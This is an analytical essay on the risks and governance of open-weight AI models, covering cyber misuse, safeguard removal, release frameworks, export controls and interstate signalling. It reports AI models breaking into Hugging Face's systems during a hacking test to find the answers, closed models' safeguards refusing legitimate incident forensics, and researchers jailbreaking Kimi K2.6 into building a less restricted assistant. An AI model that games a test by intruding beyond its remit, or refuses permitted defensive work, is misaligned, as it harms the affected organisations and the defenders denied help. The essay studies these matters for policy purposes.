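UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time." During this time, defenders can use the leading closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Suppose a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system. The hospital would be exposed to attackers with open models for two months if the lag is seven months, and for five months if the lag is four.

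The institute considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It doesn't claim that open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

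Later evidence suggests the lag is longer for the most difficult work. K3 was well behind the best American models at turning known browser flaws into attacks. In October the security company Hacktron tested whether models could adapt an attack on PHP, a programming language that much of the web relies on, to a new target. The leading models did it in hours, and the open models it tested failed, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The company expects this gap to narrow.

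Less capable models may be enough for simpler attacks. University of Toronto researchers showed that a small open model could find weaknesses and spread through a test network of 33 machines by itself, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. K3 needs expensive machines, but a criminal could easily afford to run a small model.

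### Harm that people have recorded

Tests like these measure what a model can do for an attacker, but actual harm depends on what attackers choose to do with it. The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns sexual images of people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues describe several real cases and conclude that open models add considerably to this risk.

People were already making such images with photo-editing software and simpler AI tools. One bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. But people can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person and share the result, which someone with no technical skill can then use. Many of these generators run on a phone or laptop. The developer of a closed generator can refuse requests for such images and improve its filters when people get around them. Casper and colleagues add that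 modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

It is harder to show that open models have increased fraud and hacking. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of people using language models to write phishing messages, which trick the recipient into revealing passwords or other information. Those cases are known because OpenAI could see them. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) describes reporting by The Information that, in October 2026, hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America using models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic's models are closed, and the hackers could have used Moonshot's through its hosted service, so the case doesn't show that they needed published weights.

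After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get it to help them, according to Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security. But Baker also said that much of the AI-generated malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good (Axios, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used the release of GLM-5.3 to test warnings about open models. In April 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed and concluded that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine."

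A few weeks later, during "Black October," researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his conclusion but admits he is "nervous about it." He now thinks the word "fine" understates the turbulence for anyone who wasn't expecting it.

October's events don't settle the matter. Researchers used new models from Google and OpenAI to show how attackers could exploit the PHP flaw. Attackers then combined that flaw with another to take over 24 firewalls. According to Hacktron, investigators found signs of AI tools on the attackers' machines, but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack.

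Counting known incidents tends to make open models look safer than they are. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody has such records for a model on a private server. Victims still notice many attacks, even if they never learn which model was involved. Lambert's argument is therefore some evidence against predictions of a sudden disaster, but much weaker evidence against the claim that open models have contributed to many smaller crimes.

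### How Hugging Face used an open model

The strongest practical example of open models helping defenders comes from July 2026, when a group of AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company wanted to use AI to work out what the attackers had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

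The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The passwords and other credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

At first Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI later revealed that it was GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models had been taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website, uses the episode to reverse the usual argument that open release adds risk. In its account, a closed model carried out the attack, other closed models failed to help the defenders, and an open model helped them instead.

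Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Companies with closed models could also solve the problem by checking who their customers are and relaxing the filters for security teams. OpenAI and Anthropic already give some large companies and government agencies early access to their models. But a small hospital might not have such access, and it can't wait for approval during an attack.

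More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. They also claimed that open models make flaws easier to find and correct. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and wrote that the opposite was "at least as likely," according to CBS News. Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells the hardware that open models run on, and Anthropic competes with models that people can download for free.

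### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain more if publication leads many people to look for a solution, if a solution exists, and if it can reach everyone who needs it.

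Security researchers often publish software flaws because this helps programmers fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against assuming that the same practice suits AI. A software company can fix a flaw with an update, but many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which change slowly.

Open image generators are troubling partly because no update can protect a person's face from someone who has the model and a photograph of them. Platforms can remove the resulting images and the specially trained models, but private copies remain.

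Hacking is a more mixed case. PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October that defenders could install at once, but Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier, and every affected website still had to install it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described producing the fix as slow and manual. Major technology companies and open-source projects once reported a couple of dozen critical flaws a month and now typically report about 600. If finding flaws becomes much easier than fixing them, giving everyone a better tool for finding them may help attackers more than defenders.

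In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, but defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would also keep better tools and invest in using them. Their judgement predates models that can exploit serious flaws. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computers of people who visited it in Firefox, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought that AI might favour attackers, at least in the short term.

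### Whether release makes loss of control more likely

Besides misuse by people, some researchers worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. The July attack was a limited example, since nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face.

The first argument that publication makes this worse is that the developer loses the power to intervene. OpenAI could stop its own models once it understood what they were doing. If an open model behaved dangerously on other people's machines, its developer couldn't shut it down or correct it, and some users might have removed its safety training.

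The risk of an accident also rises with the number of organisations that run a powerful model. If each organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of its model in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident among 100 organisations that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A defender of open release can reply that 1% is too high for most of the 100 organisations, because they would be running older and weaker models than the leading companies have, and few would test those models' hacking abilities with a route to the internet. If the chance for each were 0.01%, all 100 together would have about a 1% chance of an accident, the same as the single organisation in the first case, though nobody has measured the chance in either case.

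The July attack partly supports this reply. It came from closed models inside the company that made them, one of which hadn't been released in any form. New dangers may well appear inside such companies first, because they have the most capable models. OpenAI reports that its security team noticed the activity internally, but that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and use open models to reconstruct it by the time the two companies made contact.

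Outside research on published weights could also make loss of control less likely. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and AISI uses open models for some of its own work. But an institute can learn a lot from a year-old model, so this benefit doesn't require publishing the weights of every new one.

Mindgard's experiment with Kimi K2.6 shows how easily people can confuse misuse with loss of control. After the researchers got the model past its safeguards, it created an assistant with even fewer restrictions. Jim Nightingale, one of the researchers, suggested that such a model could in theory create a "swarm" of others. But K2.6 created the assistant after a person had spent days pushing it in that direction, so the experiment is better evidence about misuse than about loss of control.

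Neither of the main studies above tests the claim. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether gpt-oss could improve itself, because they thought it was far from being able to.

The cost of hardware limits the danger for now. A copy of K3 that escaped its operator's control would need about 20 data-centre accelerators to keep running, and the owner of those machines could turn them off. A smaller model could run in many more places, but it could do much less.

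## Deciding which models to release, and how

The developer of an open model can't recall the weights once they are published, so it has to finish most of its safety work beforehand. It can choose what the model learns, try to make the safeguards hard to remove, test what an attacker could turn the model into, and decide who gets access first.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

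A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still contain a lot of information about it, and a little fine-tuning can bring that information out. The developer can instead remove texts about the virus from the training data, so that the model never learns about it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had left out, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times better than existing methods applied to a finished model, and the filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues cite this study and two others in *Frontier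 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) when they call filtering one of the most durable defences available.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of the field. Even an accurate filter can do this when dangerous documents are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million documents, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The filter removes 9,900 dangerous documents and 499,500 harmless ones, so about 98% of what it removes is harmless, and it misses 100 dangerous documents. Nobody knows yet whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, need a stricter filter.

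A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or lets it look up. An attacker who has the right scientific papers can therefore get around much of the protection, though finding those papers takes some expertise.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out material on a whole field of science can produce lasting safeguards, while filtering does less to prevent toxic language or to remove a narrow scientific topic. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it's hard to tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

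Hacking may be the hardest case, because knowing how attackers exploit a flaw helps a programmer fix it. A model trained without that knowledge would probably be less useful to defenders as well as to attackers.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to protect a finished model against fine-tuning. In the two-weight model described earlier, the safeguard was a poison weight of −6, which anyone could train back towards 0. Tamper-resistant training looks for weights from which that journey takes much longer. The developer repeats three steps:

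1. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the attack brings back.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the next attack brings back less, while keeping the model good at ordinary tasks.

In simplified form, the training tries to minimise

error on ordinary tasks + λ × dangerous ability after a simulated attack

where λ is a number the developer chooses. A higher λ gives more protection but may make the model worse at ordinary work.

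The protection depends on which attacks were simulated, and real attackers can try others. Related methods, known as unlearning, are meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading versions by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Those examples can't have taught the model dangerous biology, so it must still have had the knowledge.

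Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make undoing it burdensome. Suppose removing a model's refusals takes 10 hours on one H100. At October's average rental price of $2.74 an hour, that costs about $27. If tamper-resistant training makes the job take 100 times longer, it costs $2,740. The higher price would deter many curious individuals but few criminal groups. Only one person has to pay it, because they can share the altered model with everyone else.

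A newer idea is to train a model so that selected abilities sit in a separate module, which the developer leaves out of the published file. The developer could then remove an ability without having to guess in advance which documents produce it. Researchers have shown this only at small scale. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with an authorised key, but people who need the developer's key to run a model lose the independence that supporters of open weights value.

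### Testing the model an attacker would have

Before publishing a model, a developer can test altered copies of it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before the open release of any model near the frontier. They also want testers to try other changes that people make to downloaded models, such as editing or deleting particular weights, or merging two models.

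Testing models with their safeguards removed becomes more important as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the "safety gap," the difference between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards, is wider in larger models. Suppose a small model and a large one both score 0 out of 100 on a test of dangerous chemistry because they refuse every question. Without the refusals, the small one scores 10 and the large one 60. A developer who tested them only with safeguards in place would think them equally safe.

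Testing a model doesn't make it safer, and the results can go out of date. For example, better software for connecting the model to tools could improve its abilities without changing its weights. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the tests whenever the training methods, tools or form of release change. Developers can use the new results to decide how to release the next version, but they can't recall weights they have already released.

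### Releasing to some people first

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model could help attackers as well as defenders. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings, other customers then got API access, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The delay lets a developer see how people use a model before deciding whether to publish its weights.

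How much it helps to open an API before publishing the weights depends on the length of the delay. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after the API opened. Outside testers can discover a lot in 12 days, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system can't do much in that time. During the delay, the developer also sees only how customers use the model through the API, where they can't change the weights to remove its safeguards.

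*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests that developers could let only approved researchers download their most capable models. It compares this to UK Biobank, which gives vetted scientists access to sensitive health data. But when Meta tried something similar with LLaMA, the weights soon leaked. The paper also proposes sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model on controlled machines without receiving the file. This is safer, but how much researchers can learn depends on what the operator lets them inspect and change.

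### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

A developer with all these test results still has to decide whether to publish. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues to guide that decision. It covers open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match the frontier, and leaves less capable models alone. It asks developers to consider four things together:

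- **Deployment environment:** where and under what conditions people will run the model. With an open model this could be almost anywhere, with or without supervision.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like the original developer's. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users.
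- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For an open model, this means its abilities after a capable attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because hospitals install security updates quickly.

A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. The danger depends on the environment, the threats and the model's abilities, and how much society can absorb depends on its resilience. Tse and colleagues ask developers to make an overall judgement and offer no formula for it.

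They want lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Filters and account checks can prevent much of the harm from a hosted model, so an ability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be unacceptable in one that people can download.

The developer then classifies the model as green, yellow or red. It can publish the weights of a green model with ordinary documentation and safety practices. A yellow model needs further precautions, such as a staged release or access for vetted researchers only. A red model exceeds a risk limit, for example by giving serious help with a biological attack, and the developer suspends its release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, other organisations have to limit the damage.

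### Applying the framework to a hacking model

Suppose a company has trained a model with 200 billion weights that is good at finding software flaws. It tests the model on 100 known flaws in programs that hospitals use. The company will host a model only if it turns no more than 30 of these flaws into working attacks with its safeguards on. It will release a model's weights only if the model turns no more than 20 into working attacks after someone has tried hard to alter it. These numbers are invented because the framework gives none.

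| Dimension | What the company finds |
|---|---|
| Deployment environment | At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 100 GB, so anyone can run it on two rented H100s for about $5.50 an hour |
| Threat source | A professional team could remove the refusals in days, and ordinary criminals could download its version |
| Enabling capability | 5 working attacks with the safeguards on, and 40 after fine-tuning |
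| Societal resilience | Fixes exist for few of the flaws, and many hospitals take months to install updates |

The company can offer the model through an API, because 5 is well below 30. It can't publish the weights yet, because 40 is above 20. It treats the model as yellow and gives early access to hospital security teams and the programmers who maintain the software. After three months they have fixed many of the flaws, and the altered model can attack only 15 of the 100 flaws in the updated programs.

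The company could now argue that the model is green, because society has become more resilient even though the weights haven't changed. But a hospital that hasn't installed the updates is still exposed to all 40 attacks, so the company also needs to know how many hospitals have installed them.

The decision might be different if another open model could already carry out 38 of the attacks. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider marginal risk, which would be very small in that case, but also to review regularly how much risk successive releases have added in total.

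The framework's flexibility is also its main weakness. Two careful companies could study this model and reach opposite decisions, and a careless one could describe almost any release as green. Z.ai helped write the rules, applies them to its own models and profits when people use them. The framework still matters because it shows a leading open developer accepting that some models should stay unpublished.

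Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This saves effort, but because the frontier keeps advancing, a model that counts as well below it in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model that exists today. The regular review of total risk is therefore very important.

### Tiers based on demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, also propose a range of options between open and closed. They would let developers publish most models, restrict the more dangerous ones to approved users or sandboxes, and withhold some entirely. They are stricter about the evidence needed to open a model: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all."

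The two proposals could lead to different decisions about the hacking model. If a similar open model already exists, a company following Tse and colleagues might publish its own because doing so adds little risk. Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that people can manage a model's risks, which the existence of another dangerous model doesn't provide. They also want government AI safety institutes to lead in setting thresholds and test methods, so the company wouldn't choose its own limits of 20 and 30.

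They are more wary than the Open Source Initiative of publishing training data and code along with the weights. The data and code help scientists repeat the work, but can also make it easier to retrain a model for harmful purposes. In their view, a developer could therefore increase the danger by meeting the full definition of open-source AI.

Stricter voluntary rules protect the public much less than intended if one company withholds a model and a competitor publishes an equivalent, as Özcan and colleagues recognise. In 2025 Anthropic took extra precautions with Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that Özcan and colleagues considered similarly capable overall. They compared the models on general benchmarks, which don't show that R1 was equally dangerous in biology. A law could bind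 competitors too, at least where governments can enforce it.

### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53 waives the first two requirements, but not the copyright policy or training summary, for open-source models whose developers publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model freely, so one that requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, like K3's, may not qualify.

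The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk," which are those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of the amount is

6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

Training a standard model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the limit. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the limit at about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much training data it used, but several earlier open models were trained on more than 16 trillion tokens, so K3 is probably over the limit.

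Developers of these models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. Protection against theft matters mainly before publication, because anyone can download the weights afterwards. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release and directs them towards safeguards and documentation beforehand.

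The Act doesn't ban publishing weights, even for models with systemic risk, and it has rules for people who modify them. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become its legal "provider" and take on the corresponding duties. This could work for a European company that sells a modified model, but it is much less likely to work for an anonymous person who removes the safeguards and uploads the result. Tse and colleagues say it is still unsettled who is responsible for harm from such versions.

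### What US export controls can reach

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the exemption left most open development outside the controls. The exemption was indeed odd if the rule aimed to keep dangerous abilities from other countries, since people there could download published weights but not the closed weights that companies were already guarding.

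Controlling publication would have been difficult, though. An article in Just Security argues that controls would require developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access without doing much to reduce foreign risks or misuse inside the United States. Controls may also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

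The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule with a new one on 16 November 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

In between, the Commerce Department used other powers to order the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Besides the doubts about online access described earlier, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* points out that treating an AI model itself as an item under export control was new. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the department couldn't easily rely on an existing category for model weights, because the Diffusion Rule was supposed to create one. If courts accept the department's approach, the department might also be able to stop an American company from publishing a model,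 but it couldn't give orders to a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints." Computer chips are the most obvious one, because nobody can copy them like a file. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Unlike earlier controls, it therefore covers Chinese companies that rent American chips in a third country.

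The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance," or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. That is low enough to affect companies that train large models or host them for many customers. But K3's weights fit on 20 accelerators, so the rule would do little to stop a group from running a model that is already public.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

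In July 2026, reports appeared that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The technology companies' letter mentioned earlier, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, responded to these reports. It had 77 signatories within days (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*) and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

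The signatories argue that open weights let schools, hospitals and small companies use advanced AI without paying "frontier-model prices for every task." They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, while competition lowers prices. They admit that open weights carry real risks but believe closed models are also dangerous because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a country relies on a few closed models, one failure could affect many people.

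They ask the government to provide start-ups and researchers with computing power and training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a common technique and want the law to deal separately with companies that use it unlawfully to copy closed models.

Most of the signatories would profit from these policies. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers, while Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models that other companies paid to train. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that would otherwise have to buy access from a few large suppliers. OpenAI's signature is more surprising, since the company earns most of its money from closed models. But it also publishes open ones, and it had its own reasons to discourage government restrictions.

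Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and he described those without dangerous abilities as "a public good." He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that a ban on open models wouldn't prevent this, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyber or biological attacks, but he wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses," so stopping those businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help much.

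Amodei supports three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping large-scale distillation of American models, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He disagrees that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his main example. An attacker with a capable model might produce a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

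Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and says this has never been his goal. But the measures he prefers would also benefit Anthropic. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. A testing requirement would cost Anthropic less than it would cost many competitors, because Anthropic already pays for extensive safety testing. Commercial interests don't invalidate his argument about biology or the argument about competition in the letter NVIDIA supports.

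The two sides are closer than their public quarrel suggested, since both oppose a ban and want targeted action against unlawful copying. They differ mainly on what should happen before a powerful open model is released. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms." Amodei wants tests before release, because a demonstrated harm from an engineered virus could be a pandemic. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position similar to his on this point. It calls a ban "a terrible idea" but rejects the conclusion that open models should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

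Amodei's proposal does not specify what happens when a model fails the test. A company with a closed model can often add a filter and try again. For an open model, a filter wouldn't count, and retraining on safer data could cost as much as starting over. Applying the same test to both could therefore stop developers from publishing their most capable models while letting companies sell access to similar ones. Supporters of testing can reply that this outcome would reflect a real difference in danger. Amodei mentions the research on separate modules as one way open developers might pass.

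He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because China's government has its own reasons to fear them.

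## Whether a released model can reassure a rival state

The United States and China would struggle to agree on safety tests without a way to manage their mutual suspicion, which already extends to each other's AI models. US officials have considered extra security reviews for Chinese open-weight systems. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that such tit-for-tat measures could undermine the two governments' talks on AI.

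Published weights seem to partly reassure a rival state, because its government can test the model for itself. But even if the government is satisfied with the model, it may still fear the country it came from.

### Trust in a model and trust in a state

Suppose the finance ministry of country A downloads a model made in country B, runs it on its own machines and finds over months of testing that it works safely. The ministry now has some trust in the model, though no test can rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

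Confidence in B's model doesn't mean that A trusts B. To trust B's intentions, A would have to believe that B prefers returning cooperation to exploiting it. B could publish an excellent, harmless model while planning to invade A's neighbour. A could also trust an ally completely and still reject its model because the model writes insecure code.

States can also cooperate without trusting each other if each can verify what the other does. Arms control between enemies depends on this. If state A would quickly catch state B breaking an agreement, and B would then lose more than it had gained, B has a reason to comply even if it would like to cheat.

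Published weights clearly help build trust in the model. They could also help with the other two problems. A might learn about B's intentions from B's decision to publish, or A and B might agree on rules for published models and check compliance by testing the files.

### What a release reveals about intentions

Any government can say that it means no harm, so a rival learns little from hearing it. The rival learns more from a costly signal, an action that a state with hostile intentions would be less willing to take. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

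An invented example shows how much depends on this difference. Suppose A thinks it 40% likely that B seeks only security and 60% likely that B is aggressive. A also believes that a security-seeking state would publish its leading model with probability 0.8 and an aggressive one with probability 0.2. B then publishes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that B seeks only security is now

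(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73%

But an aggressive state might publish too, to earn money or to win influence abroad. If it would do so with probability 0.7, the result is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.74 ≈ 43%

| Chance that an aggressive state publishes | A's belief that B seeks only security, if B publishes | The same belief, if B doesn't publish |
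|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 31% |

Whether this matters depends on how confident A needs to be before it cooperates. Suppose A gains 2 points from restraint if B is also restrained, and loses 3 if B takes advantage of A's restraint. If p is the probability A assigns to B being restrained, A breaks even when 2p = 3(1 − p), or p = 60%. A would therefore risk cooperating if it were 73% confident of B's restraint, but not if it were 43% confident.

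The last column shows how A could read too much into secrecy. If A wrongly assumes that security-seeking states publish their best models 80% of the time and aggressive ones only 20% of the time, its belief that B is security-seeking drops from 40% to 14% when B doesn't publish. But B's companies may just want to charge for access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

In the case with 0.7, each further release adds little reassurance, because a security-seeking state is only 8/7 times as likely as an aggressive one to release a model. A would have to see 11 such releases, each of them independent evidence, before its belief that B is security-seeking reached 73%. If B's companies publish all their models for the same commercial reason, A learns almost nothing from the eleventh release that it didn't learn from the first.

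### Why the signal is probably weak

The real figures are unknown, but the second row of the table seems closer to the truth. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes both governments as promoting open models, the United States within a preferred group of countries and China at home and abroad. The 2025 US AI Action Plan credits open models with "geostrategic value." A Chinese official who reads that phrase has little reason to take the next American release as a sign of goodwill, and Chinese companies have commercial motives for publishing their models.

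A release may also not show what a state intends, because companies decide whether to publish most models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2023 that companies' interests may differ from those of the states where they are based. Rivals don't always make this distinction. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power. But a rival that fears a company's model because the government could take it over has less reason to be reassured by the company's releases, because the government could stop those too.

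A release might be a stronger signal of peaceful intent if an aggressive state would lose more from it than a peaceful one, and there is some reason to think it would. A state that plans to use its lead in AI against others loses part of that lead when it publishes its best model, while a state with no such plan loses mainly revenue. This argument doesn't apply to a model that is already behind the rival's, because there is no lead to lose.

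Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, gives an example of a signal that worked. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev persuaded American leaders that the Soviet Union was no longer expansionist, largely through dramatic steps to withdraw from Europe that an expansionist leader wouldn't have taken. A Soviet army that had left Europe could no longer attack from there, but a state that publishes a model keeps its own copy, with all its abilities, and gives up only the advantage of being the sole holder.

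### When an aggressive state has more reason to signal

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might attack before the United States acquired such a system. They don't discuss publishing weights as a signal, but much of their reasoning applies to it.

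They divide costly signals into four kinds, which CSET had earlier applied to AI:

- **Tying hands:** a state makes a public promise that would damage its reputation if it broke it.
- **Sunk costs:** it pays at once and can't get the money back, whatever it does later.
- **Installment costs:** it commits itself to continuing payments, such as the upkeep of a monitoring system.
- **Reducible costs:** it pays at once but recovers some of the cost if it behaves as promised.

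Publishing a model is mostly a sunk cost. Once the weights are out, the developer has lost exclusive control of them whether or not its government later keeps the peace. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are poor signals of peaceful intent when the state sending them expects an overwhelming advantage. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, because it can wait and then dominate everyone else. It will therefore accept any loss that a peaceful state would accept. In the example above, the 0.2 would rise to 0.8 or higher, and a release would no longer increase A's trust.

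A promise to keep publishing would constrain the state a little, but breaking it would only damage the state's reputation, which may not worry a state that has become far stronger than all others. The state's intentions can also change. A government that sincerely publishes its models in 2026 might lose an election in 2028, or become more ambitious as its power grows.

Reducible costs look more promising. For example, a state might place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which returns them only if the state keeps its word. An ordinary release doesn't work this way, because good behaviour doesn't restore the exclusive control that the developer gave up.

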